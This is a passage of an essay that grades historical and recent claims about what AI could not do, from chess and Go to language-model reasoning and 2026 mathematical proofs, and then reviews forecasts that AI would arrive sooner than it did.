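In August 1968 The Spectator's *The brain game* reported from a computing congress in Edinburgh that Greenblatt's program was succeeding at tournament chess, after years of middling attempts. In the same month and city, David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet the AI researchers John McCarthy and Donald Michie that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. Papert later joined the bet against him.

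Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating CHESS 4.7, a successor to the program that had surprised Dreyfus, by 3½ to 1½. He admitted that CHESS 4.7 was much stronger than he had thought possible when he made the bet. In 1989 he lost all four games of a match against Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue.

His forecast was correct, but anyone who remembers only the 1989 defeat will wrongly count him among the people who underestimated machines. The AI researchers were wrong in this case, because they expected faster progress than occurred.

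In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated, without giving a date, that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, refuted this.

Hofstadter had changed his mind a year before, when an earlier version of Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't. This was a real concession, though he lowered his opinion of chess without raising his opinion of the machine. In 2023, after fluent chatbots arrived, he went further and said in an interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing.

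The shortest-lived forecast came from the AI researcher Drew McDermott. After Kasparov won the first match in 1996, McDermott told his introductory class that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he wrote that he and many others had "been proved wrong".

According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, most experts predicted that Kasparov would score at least four points out of six in the 1997 match, but he scored 2½. He had scored four in 1996, so they had expected Deep Blue to do no better after another year of work. They had some reason to, since Kasparov's rating had just reached its highest level ever and IBM had kept its preparations secret.

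### Go

Two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, *The New York Times* quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist, as saying it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat humans at Go. He pointed out that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months of learning. Go has far more possible moves than chess, and it is much harder to judge who is winning midway through a game, so Deep Blue's brute-force approach would not have worked.

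By 2014 the estimates were much shorter. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, told *Wired* that it would take maybe ten years for a program to beat the best human players, and added that he didn't like making predictions. In *Superintelligence*, published that year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom reached about the same figure by extrapolating from Go programs' recent improvement of roughly one rank a year.

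AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the European Go champion in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. It used neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical connections. Its designers trained them first on human games and then on games the program played against itself. The networks picked out promising moves and rated positions, and AlphaGo used them to search the sequences of moves that could follow.

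Dreyfus had described these requirements fairly well. In 1965 he classified chess and Go as games that require both "global intuition" and detailed "counting out", but he wrongly thought that a digital computer could supply only the counting.

The Go forecasts also show that checking a guess against a trend baseline may not reveal an error. Coulom's judgment and Bostrom's extrapolation agreed, but both were about eight years too late because neither allowed for a new method that would improve programs much faster than before.

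### Translation and conversation

The early pessimists about translation were more successful. Anthony Oettinger of Harvard produced the first mechanical dictionary in 1954, and five US government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation over the next ten years. In 1963 Oettinger called the outlook for fully automatic, high-quality translation "grim". Programs still couldn't use context to choose the right word, and they found several possible structures in sentences that human readers found unambiguous. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that nobody had yet produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". The US government then cancelled all its funding for machine translation projects.

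The committee's claim was about the near future, and it proved correct. Usable translation of general text became common only decades later, with programs that learned from large collections of existing translations. Google moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016. Taube had gone further in his 1961 book, arguing that translation needs intuition, because the words of two languages don't match one to one, and that a computer can't have intuition. The problem he identified was real, but he gave little reason to think that no machine could solve it.

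Muehlhauser quotes a more careful forecast that Shannon made in 1963. Shannon thought that first-rate translation would require computers to have at least a primitive notion of meaning, and that this might take some time and significant innovation.

Dreyfus's claims about language and common sense lasted longer than those about chess, partly because he narrowed them. In 1965 he wrote that machines able to cope with everyday language "could not be digital computers". By 1992 he was arguing against programs made of facts and rules. He argued that common sense consists mostly of know-how, such as the many ways of sitting appropriately in different kinds of chair, and that writing all of it down as facts was hopeless. He now said that nobody had proved this kind of AI impossible, but that it had reached a dead end. He called his work since 1965 "a repeatedly revised attempt to justify my intuition".

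On the NewsHour, Dennett challenged Dreyfus to name tasks that MIT's humanoid robot Cog would never manage, and to promise not to change his criteria later. Dreyfus answered that Cog wouldn't be able to understand natural language if its makers programmed it with symbolic rules. But he saw no reason why a computer that simulated the brain's neurons should not be intelligent.

That claim still holds after ChatGPT. Large language models are neural networks, which resemble a brain only loosely. They learn from enormous amounts of text, and nobody writes their grammar or common sense by hand. But they run on digital computers, so the 1965 version of the claim was wrong if conversation as good as ChatGPT's counts as coping with everyday language.

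Muehlhauser reads the 1965 paper more kindly. He thinks Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one running the programs of his day, and that his criticisms of those programs were largely correct. Muehlhauser is right about the criticisms, but his reading of "digital computer" is hard to accept because the paper says progress must await a different sort of computer, and Dreyfus knew of programs that learned.

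Some descriptions of chatbots became outdated as quickly as the one about amateur chess. Communications of the ACM quotes the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, whose 2021 book says that most internet chatbots use canned scripts, hold superficial conversations and "are not AI". This was a reasonable description of the programs that existed then, but ChatGPT appeared the following year.

The same column also claims that producing text one word at a time works against new ideas and insights, a milder form of the last item on Turing's list. Its author devised six variants of a well-known probability puzzle about a game show, each a word or two different from the original, and ChatGPT gave the wrong advice on all of them. This part of the criticism can be corrected, unlike a general remark about "faking", because anyone can put the same six questions to a later model.

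### The Winograd schema challenge

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test meant to be harder to fake than conversation. Each question asks what a pronoun refers to. For example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and the machine has to say what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. People find this easy because they know how objects fit inside one another. Levesque wanted questions that a program couldn't answer just by counting which words often occur together, and he argued that anything that did well on them would very probably be thinking in the full human sense.

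In a 2016 contest, the best program scored 58% in the opening round, while the organizers wanted at least 90%. By 2019 several language models had passed 90%. Their developers had first trained them on large amounts of ordinary text and then on many questions of the same type.

In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Vid Kocijan, Ernest Davis and colleagues accepted that machines had beaten the test. They still thought machines lacked common sense, because the same kinds of system failed at other commonsense problems, so they gave up the idea that passing the test required understanding. Davis and his co-author Leora Morgenstern were partly judging their own work, since they had helped Levesque write the fuller account of the challenge in 2012.

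Their reason was good, because errors elsewhere are evidence. But they gave it after the success, and a reader in 2012 would have expected a 90% score to mean much more.

### What the claimants did next

| Claim | Date | Kind | Outcome | Claimant's revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's list: no machine will learn from experience or use words properly | Reported 1950 | Never | Learning: checkers program by 1965. Words: ChatGPT in 2022, by most standards | Claimants unnamed |
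| Taube: machines cannot play chess | 1960 | Never | No chess result could settle it | None; he died in 1965 |
| Dreyfus: major progress in chess, Go and language needs a new sort of computer | 1965 | By a given method | Wrong for chess (1997) and Go (2016); wrong for language if fluent conversation counts | Narrowed it to programs made of facts and rules |
| Advisory committee: no general machine translation in immediate prospect | 1966 | Not soon | Right | None needed |
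| Levy: no program will beat him within ten years | 1968 | Not before a date | Right in 1978; he lost in 1989 | Admitted in 1978 that programs were stronger than he had expected |
| Hofstadter: no pure chess program will beat everyone | 1979 | Never | Wrong in 1997 | Conceded, and decided that chess doesn't need thought |
| Dreyfus: some experts will keep beating the best programs | 1979 | By a given method | Wrong for chess in 1997 | Said everybody knew computers would win; named a new test |
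| McDermott: many years before computers challenge the best players | 1996 | Not soon | Wrong in 1997 | Conceded |
| Hut: perhaps a century for Go | 1997 | Rough date | 2016 | Not known |
| Coulom: maybe ten years for Go | 2014 | Rough date | 2016 | Not known |
| Levesque: success on Winograd questions would show thinking | 2011 | Proposed test | Above 90% by 2019 | Two co-authors accepted the defeat and rejected the test |

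Hofstadter and McDermott said they had been wrong. Dreyfus narrowed his claims twice, and named a new test only when Dennett pressed him. "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge" accepted that machines had passed the test, but withdrew the earlier claim about what passing would show. Some critics did admit defeat, contrary to the common complaint that they never do, but only McDermott did so without giving a new account of what the task had required or naming a new limit.

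The table can't provide a reliable error rate, because people remember the claims about AI's limits that failed and tend to forget the ones that held. In 1963, for example, Shannon wrote that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve networks "within the next decade or two". He was right, since the revival of neural networks that Dreyfus described came in the 1980s, but his forecast rarely appears in lists of expert statements about AI.

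People who collect forecasts also introduce bias. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in a set of 65 published predictions of human-level AI came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists, and people one blogger interviewed. He suspected that searchers with different acquaintances would have found a different set.

The table's failures are also fewer than they look. Apart from the smaller items on Turing's list, they come from about three surprises: fast search in chess, learned judgment in Go, and language models. Deep Blue's win in a single match refuted the claims of Hofstadter, McDermott and Dreyfus (1979), and AlphaGo's win in another came earlier than both Go estimates.

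These cases can show how people arrived at the limits they set for AI. Dreyfus and Hut started from the weakness of existing programs, much as Turing's diagnosis would suggest, and the experts of 1997 started from the previous year's score. Shannon gave a similar explanation in 1963. He wrote that people extend the past in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially, so prophecies are usually "far too conservative". But applying his rule to Simon's chess prediction would have moved its date earlier than 1967, and no machine fulfilled the prediction until 1997.

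## Claims about coding, reasoning and mathematics since 2020

It took 32 years to disprove Dreyfus's 1965 claim about chess. People who have made claims about language models since 2020 have often learned within three years whether they were right, and there are recordings of several of them making the claims. Most of these claims are about the limits of language models rather than of machines in general. LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, two of the best-known critics, both think that machines could one day match people, but they doubt that language models will do so.

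### Physical common sense

In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast soon after Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021, Yann LeCun described putting an object on a table and then pushing the table. Everybody knows the object will move too. LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this, and said that a machine trained on text, even "your GPT 5000", is "never going to learn about this".

The claim failed quickly. The first version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained on text and computer code, could usually answer questions of this kind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that GPT-4 did so with ease a year after LeCun spoke. LeCun's mistake was to assume that a model can learn only what a text spells out. Few writers explain that things on a table move with it, but many describe bumped tables and spilled drinks, and a model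 that predicts those sentences well has to pick up the regularity behind them. (The original question is now a poor test, since the transcript of the interview is itself a text that explains the answer. A tester would have to invent a new arrangement of objects.)

In the same interview, LeCun also made the broader claim that nobody can make a machine intelligent purely from text, because text holds so little information about the world. He later gave figures for this in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. A large language model learns from about 10¹³ tokens, or pieces of words, at roughly two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes in total. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at 20 megabytes a second the child's eyes have delivered about 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times as much. The arithmetic is correct, but it counts raw data. What a child sees changes little from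 one second to the next, so the comparison doesn't show how much of that data a learner needs.

Yann LeCun repeated in November 2026 that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, according to the Chinese news site 新浪网 (*杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*, 2026). This claim is now hard to test because the leading companies also train their models on images, so a success by one of those models would not count against it.

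LeCun also made an older argument about driving in the first interview, where he asked why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours when machines could not learn it from millions of hours of simulated practice. He repeated the comparison in Seoul in October 2026, as 凤凰网 reported in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), and added that nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere or a robot that does new tasks without training. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave language models a simulated humanoid and ten tasks, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is better than LeCun's comments suggest but well short of what he asks for, so his claim about robots and cars stands for now.

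### Reasoning and planning

In May 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Meta AI Head*, LeCun told the *Financial Times* that large language models "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term" and cannot plan hierarchically, meaning they can't break a goal into smaller ones.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, made a more careful version of the claim in February 2024. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, he and his colleagues argued that language models cannot plan "by themselves" or reliably check their own plans. They proposed having a language model suggest plans and a separate program verify them.

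Kambhampati's group already had a test, Blocksworld, in which a model has to list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. The best ordinary language model solved about 63% of the problems. When the researchers replaced the usual words with misleading ones and left the logic unchanged, ordinary models solved almost none, which suggests that they had been relying on familiar phrasing. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Kambhampati's group tested it within weeks, and it solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the reworded ones. The group called this a very large improvement and put o1 in a new category, the large reasoning model, but noted that it did much worse on longer problems. The original claim therefore still held, but only for ordinary language models, which companies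 were about to replace.

In June 2025 researchers at Apple questioned the new category too. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues) tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could raise step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain number of disks, and near that point the models began to write less reasoning instead of more. Marcus discussed the results under the title *A knockout blow for LLMs?*

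Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the grant maker Open Philanthropy, replied that much of the collapse came from how the Apple team set up the test. Solving the puzzle with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks need 32,767, and a model that has to print every move runs out of room. Models could write a short program that prints the moves. Another puzzle, about ferrying people across a river, had no solution in its larger versions, but the scoring still counted the models as failing. Lawsen's reply doesn't explain everything, since some models failed well before they ran out of room. But the Apple paper showed at most that models without tools make mistakes in long mechanical procedures, as people do without pen and paper. Six weeks later, two companies' models wrote Olympiad proofs at gold-medal standard, and OpenAI's did it without tools.

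François Chollet has been unusually willing to say in advance what would change his mind. After OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on his first set of ARC puzzles in December 2024, or 88% with far more computing power, he called it a genuine breakthrough and predicted that o3 would score below 30% on the next version. It scored about 3%, but other models solved most of the new version within a year of its release. He had also said that the series would end when nobody could think up tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, and that general intelligence would then have arrived. A third version, made of small games whose rules the player has to discover, follows the same plan, so he hasn't changed his standard.

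### Coding

In 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet against Musk's suggestion that machines would have general intelligence by 2029. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) recount that other people added money until the stake reached $500,000, and that Musk never replied. Marcus listed five things he thought AI would not do in 2029, and he would lose if it did three of them. The five were following a film, answering questions about a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, turning any proof from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check, and reliably writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or in conversation with a non-expert.

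*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, had reached 53% by the end of 2025. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) takes its figure from Anthropic's securities filing. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code themselves.

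None of this settles Marcus's coding test, which requires code that is reliably free of bugs. The share of code that a model writes does not measure how often that code is correct if engineers still need to review it. The closest result to a pass came in mathematics in November 2026, when a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude released 17 million lines of code that compiled without errors and that independent programs verified. But unlike most code, this was a proof, which a machine can check completely, and an expert directed the work.

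Marcus's first offer of a bet was not accepted, but in late 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI. Marcus bet that AI would do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The list keeps most of the tasks from the first offer and adds harder ones, such as writing a Pulitzer-worthy book and making a Nobel-worthy discovery. The deadline is two years earlier than before, but Marcus now loses only if AI does at least 80% of the tasks, up from 60%. Neither deadline has passed.

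### Mathematics

Mathematics gives the fullest record, because a proof is either right or wrong and mathematicians keep lists of unsolved problems. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original problems that can take a specialist hours or days. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, expected the problems to "resist AIs for several years at least". According to Todd, the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026, 22 months after the benchmark was published.

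FrontierMath problems have known answers, as Olympiad problems do. After the Olympiad gold of July 2025, the obvious next barrier was a result nobody had found before. Marcus had already pointed to this barrier in *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, arguing that Nobel-level science needs sound logic, reliable causal reasoning and originality, none of which was "firmly in the grasp of current AI". Todd, who is much more optimistic about AI, admits he held a similar view, that there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

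He also reports that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict that AI would soon solve important open problems in mathematics, and that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026). The result was novel, at least in the sense that experts had looked for an answer for 80 years. More famous problems remained unsolved. The best known are the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of them by 2026. AI researchers surveyed in late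 2024 had estimated that AI would first solve a problem of that kind in about 2054.

#### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize problem asks whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal system had found a flow that breaks down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that starts from rest under a smooth outside force, then spirals inward, stretches and speeds up while its total energy stays finite. Proving any one of the four statements in the official problem settles it, and this result establishes the two that amount to a disproof.

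About 10,000 copies of the model worked at once, exchanged 2.7 million messages and reached the proof after 88 hours. Another model then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI had tried its model on all six open Millennium problems, and The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any".

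The objections were about whose idea it was. Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had shown how to build a breakdown by stacking infinitely many smooth flows, but the outside force in their construction was too rough for the prize problem. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's system relied heavily on their strategy. The agents added a way to keep the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two Spaniards the heroes of the story.

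There was also a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems with AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI started its effort after hearing rumors of their progress. Scientific American reported that OpenAI denied their work had influenced its own, though its solution to the full problem followed a similar method. OpenAI could not rule out that data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The dispute matters less for the record of claims about AI's limits, since both teams got their results with AI.

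OpenAI's staff also steered the work. They chose the problems and told some groups of agents to look for a proof and others for a disproof. When a smaller group solved a simpler problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later, the staff passed the most useful ideas from one group to another. A claim that AI could not do this without human direction would therefore still have held in September.

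The proof has passed the Lean check, but the Clay Institute could take several years to recognize it, and OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. A forecast question that resolves only when the prize is awarded could stay open long after mathematicians know the answer.

#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A result in October answered much of the objection about human direction. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that solving 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Computer scientists had used it for years to argue that many other problems are hard. OpenAI's AI refuted it, as *The New York Times* (2026) reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. Anthropic (October 2026) published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* and stated that an internal model had found the core algorithm with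 no human input.

A skeptic could still have made a narrower claim, that AI was perhaps good at finding counterexamples but could not build the long theory behind a positive proof. The results on unit distances, fluids and 3-SAT had each refuted a conjecture by producing a counterexample, respectively an arrangement of points, a vortex and an algorithm.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

That line would have lasted less than a month, because on 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a known estimate. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he steered the work, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to a setting that might let him combine two ideas.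 He credits Claude with a key suggestion near the end. OpenAI had tried its model on the same problem without success eleven weeks earlier, in September, but it moved its agents to Navier–Stokes partway through, so the failure was weak evidence at best about what AI could do.

Checking the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, first confirmed that the theorem was the right one by comparing it with the statement experts had already placed in Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several independent programs then checked the proof, including two that are mathematically guaranteed not to accept a false one. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran all 175,187 modules through Lean's core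 checker, which rejected none.

The remaining complaint is that nobody can read the proof. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, gives its length as more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians made much the same complaint in 1976, when a computer checked the many cases in the proof of the four-color theorem, and many of them value a proof mainly for what it explains. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) notes that the proof still needs a definitive exposition for human readers. Writing one may be another barrier for AI models, and this could be tested.

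### Are these still language models?

Marcus, LeCun and Kambhampati could reply that nobody has refuted their claims, because the systems of 2026 differ from the language models they criticized. Developers now use reinforcement learning to reward a model for correct answers, let it run code and look things up, and have thousands of copies search for a solution together. Whether this defense works depends on what each critic originally ruled out.

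Kambhampati has the best case, because he wrote "by themselves" beforehand and described the addition he thought would work, an outside program that checks the model's suggestions. Lean is such a program. But OpenAI says the agents found their proof before another model translated it into Lean, so a formal checker doesn't explain the discovery, although the agents could run code while they worked. His claim was also useful as a forecast for only a short time, since o1 appeared seven months after the paper.

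Marcus had also made firm claims. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argued that pure scaling had failed to produce general intelligence. He may well be right, and developers' heavy use of other techniques suggests that they don't rely on scaling alone. The World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”* presents his more recent argument, that the field is quietly abandoning the idea and compensating in other ways. But these arguments don't defend everything he has said. In Hoffmann's interview with him, *‘Not on the Best Path’*, he said that large language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns", yet developers got much of the later progress by building on those same models. His phrase "pure fantasy", as Todd quotes it, was about what AI would achieve by any method, not just by scaling.

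LeCun's case is the weakest, because his technical argument applies to the new systems as well. He reasoned that a language model produces its answer one token at a time, and that each token carries some probability e of taking it off the path to a correct answer. If the errors are independent and the model can't recover from them, an answer of n tokens stays on the path with probability

P = (1 − e)ⁿ,

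which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, or roughly 13 million each. Even if only one token in a million went wrong, an agent would have had about one chance in 440,000 of getting through its share without an error. The agents must have made plenty of errors and recovered from them. LeCun had acknowledged that independence was a strong assumption, and it proved to be the wrong one. Reinforcement learning and tools help a model to notice and repair its mistakes, but they don't change the fact that it writes one token after another.

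He has since narrowed his position. In Seoul he said that language models do well at coding and mathematics because those involve predictable sequences, and that most of the physical world is much harder to predict. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still calling language models a dead end in July 2026. His new view fits the evidence better than his old one, but the search for a proof that mathematicians had failed to find since 1859 is hard to describe as a predictable sequence. He had also denied in 2024 that these models could reason at all.

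### Claims that still stand

| Claim | Date | Kind | Standing in December 2026 | Claimant's revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun: a text-trained machine will never learn that an object moves with its table | About 2022 | Never, by a given method | Wrong within about a year | Kept the broader claim about text |
| Marcus: AI will pass fewer than three of five tests in 2029 | 2022 | Not before a date | Open | New bet in 2024: fewer than eight of ten by the end of 2027 |
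| Kambhampati: language models cannot plan by themselves | 2024 | By a given method | Stands for the models of the time; o1 did far better | Tested o1 at once and gave it a new category |
| LeCun: language models cannot reason | 2024 | By a given method | Wrong for mathematics | Now credits them with coding and mathematics |
| Tao: FrontierMath will resist for several years at least | 2024 | Not soon | Wrong; 94% after 22 months | Not known |
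| Chollet: o3 will score below 30% on the next ARC puzzles | 2024 | About one system | Right | None needed; issued a third version |
| Marcus: scaling alone has not produced general intelligence | 2025 | By a given method | Stands | None needed |
| Marcus: Schmidt's mathematics forecast is "pure fantasy" | 2025 | Not soon | Wrong by autumn 2026 | Not known |

The best evidence of a remaining limit comes from ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often judges find the result at least as good as a professional's. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best generally available model, and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so even the better of the two fails on most projects. Unlike with Olympiad problems or proofs, no program can check the results,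 and a client may reject work over a flaw the agent missed.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) found that the best AI agent could complete 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. As of December 2026, it is still correct to say that agents can't do most of these projects. But a claim that they *will not* do most of them needs a date, because the best score has risen by nearly 39 points in 13 months.

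## Predictions that AI would arrive sooner than it did

People have also predicted that machines would do certain things by a given date, and machines did them late or still can't do them. Readers need to consider these predictions as well as the supposed limits that AI has passed to tell whether forecasters lean towards caution or make mistakes in both directions.

### The first timetables

Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction of a computer chess champion within ten years came true thirty years late. In 1960 he made his best-known forecast, that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser read the sentence in context and found it less sweeping than it sounds. Simon also wrote that people would keep their greatest advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face service. He was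 describing what machines could do technically, without claiming that they would do everything more cheaply. The forecast was still wrong, because machines in 1980 could do very little of the work that people did.

The evidence about John McCarthy is second-hand. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. By 1977 McCarthy was saying that it would need "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and take between five and 500 years, a range so wide that the prediction could hardly be wrong.

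The most extreme forecast of the period may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article was unreliable in other ways, for example calling Alan Turing "Ronald". But Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

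The British mathematician I. J. Good revised his forecasts for AI. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, which meant 1979. In 1962 he said 1978, and in 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1959 and 1970 his predicted date moved about 15 years later, though his descriptions of the machine varied, so these are not quite forecasts of the same thing.

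Many computer scientists were less optimistic than these men. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50. Muehlhauser examined whether this history of hype is a reason to discount today's forecasts, and doubted that it is. The hype was worst from 1956 to about 1973, and many researchers then learned from its failure. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow job. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992.

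### Fifteen to twenty-five years away

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on a database of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. Of 62 expert forecasts, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert forecasts (39%). Armstrong and Sotala call this weak evidence that experts prefer that distance. They also tested the joke that experts predict AI just in time to save them from dying, and found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

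The saying "AI is always twenty years away" describes about a third of the experts. Repeatedly predicting that AI is twenty years away isn't irrational if the chance of a breakthrough is the same every year. A more serious problem is that the experts' forecasts looked almost identical to the non-experts', which suggests that knowing the field did not help anyone predict the timing. Armstrong and Sotala had expected this, because experts do badly at tasks where they get no feedback. They also thought that steady work is much easier to schedule than insight, and pointed out that mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will solve a major problem such as the Riemann hypothesis.

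The paper's conclusion from its 15 failed forecasts is too strong. These forecasts looked just like the others, so Armstrong and Sotala conclude that recent forecasts may well contain the same errors. But human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every forecast in the database was either too early or still open. Every failed forecast would have been too early even if the forecasters had no bias.

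AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about the future of AI, later removed duplicates, survey averages and some entries collected in a biased way from the data. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* contains the remaining 65 forecasts. All six made before 1980 predicted a shorter wait for AI than the median of 30 years. If early forecasters were no different from later ones, the chance of that would be one half to the sixth power, or 1.6%. After that, the typical wait shows no clear trend. The founders of the field seem to have been unusually optimistic, although the evidence is only six forecasts from a small circle.

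### Radiologists, robotaxis and superhuman AI

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the forecast as missed. The number of US radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage. These figures show that the advice was bad, but they are weaker evidence about the forecast, because hospitals could keep hiring radiologists for their other work even if a program read scans more accurately.

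Elon Musk's forecasts about self-driving cars were more clearly wrong. In April 2019 he told investors that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla did not carry paying passengers without anyone in the driver's seat until June 2025, when it started with a handful of cars in part of Austin, Texas.

According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Musk also said in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. He didn't name a test, but if the test is ordinary paid work, he was clearly wrong, because in October 2025 even the best agent failed on nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

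### Ninety percent of the code

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most closely examined of these forecasts on 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and possibly nearly all of it within a year. He said programmers would still decide what to build and how to design it.

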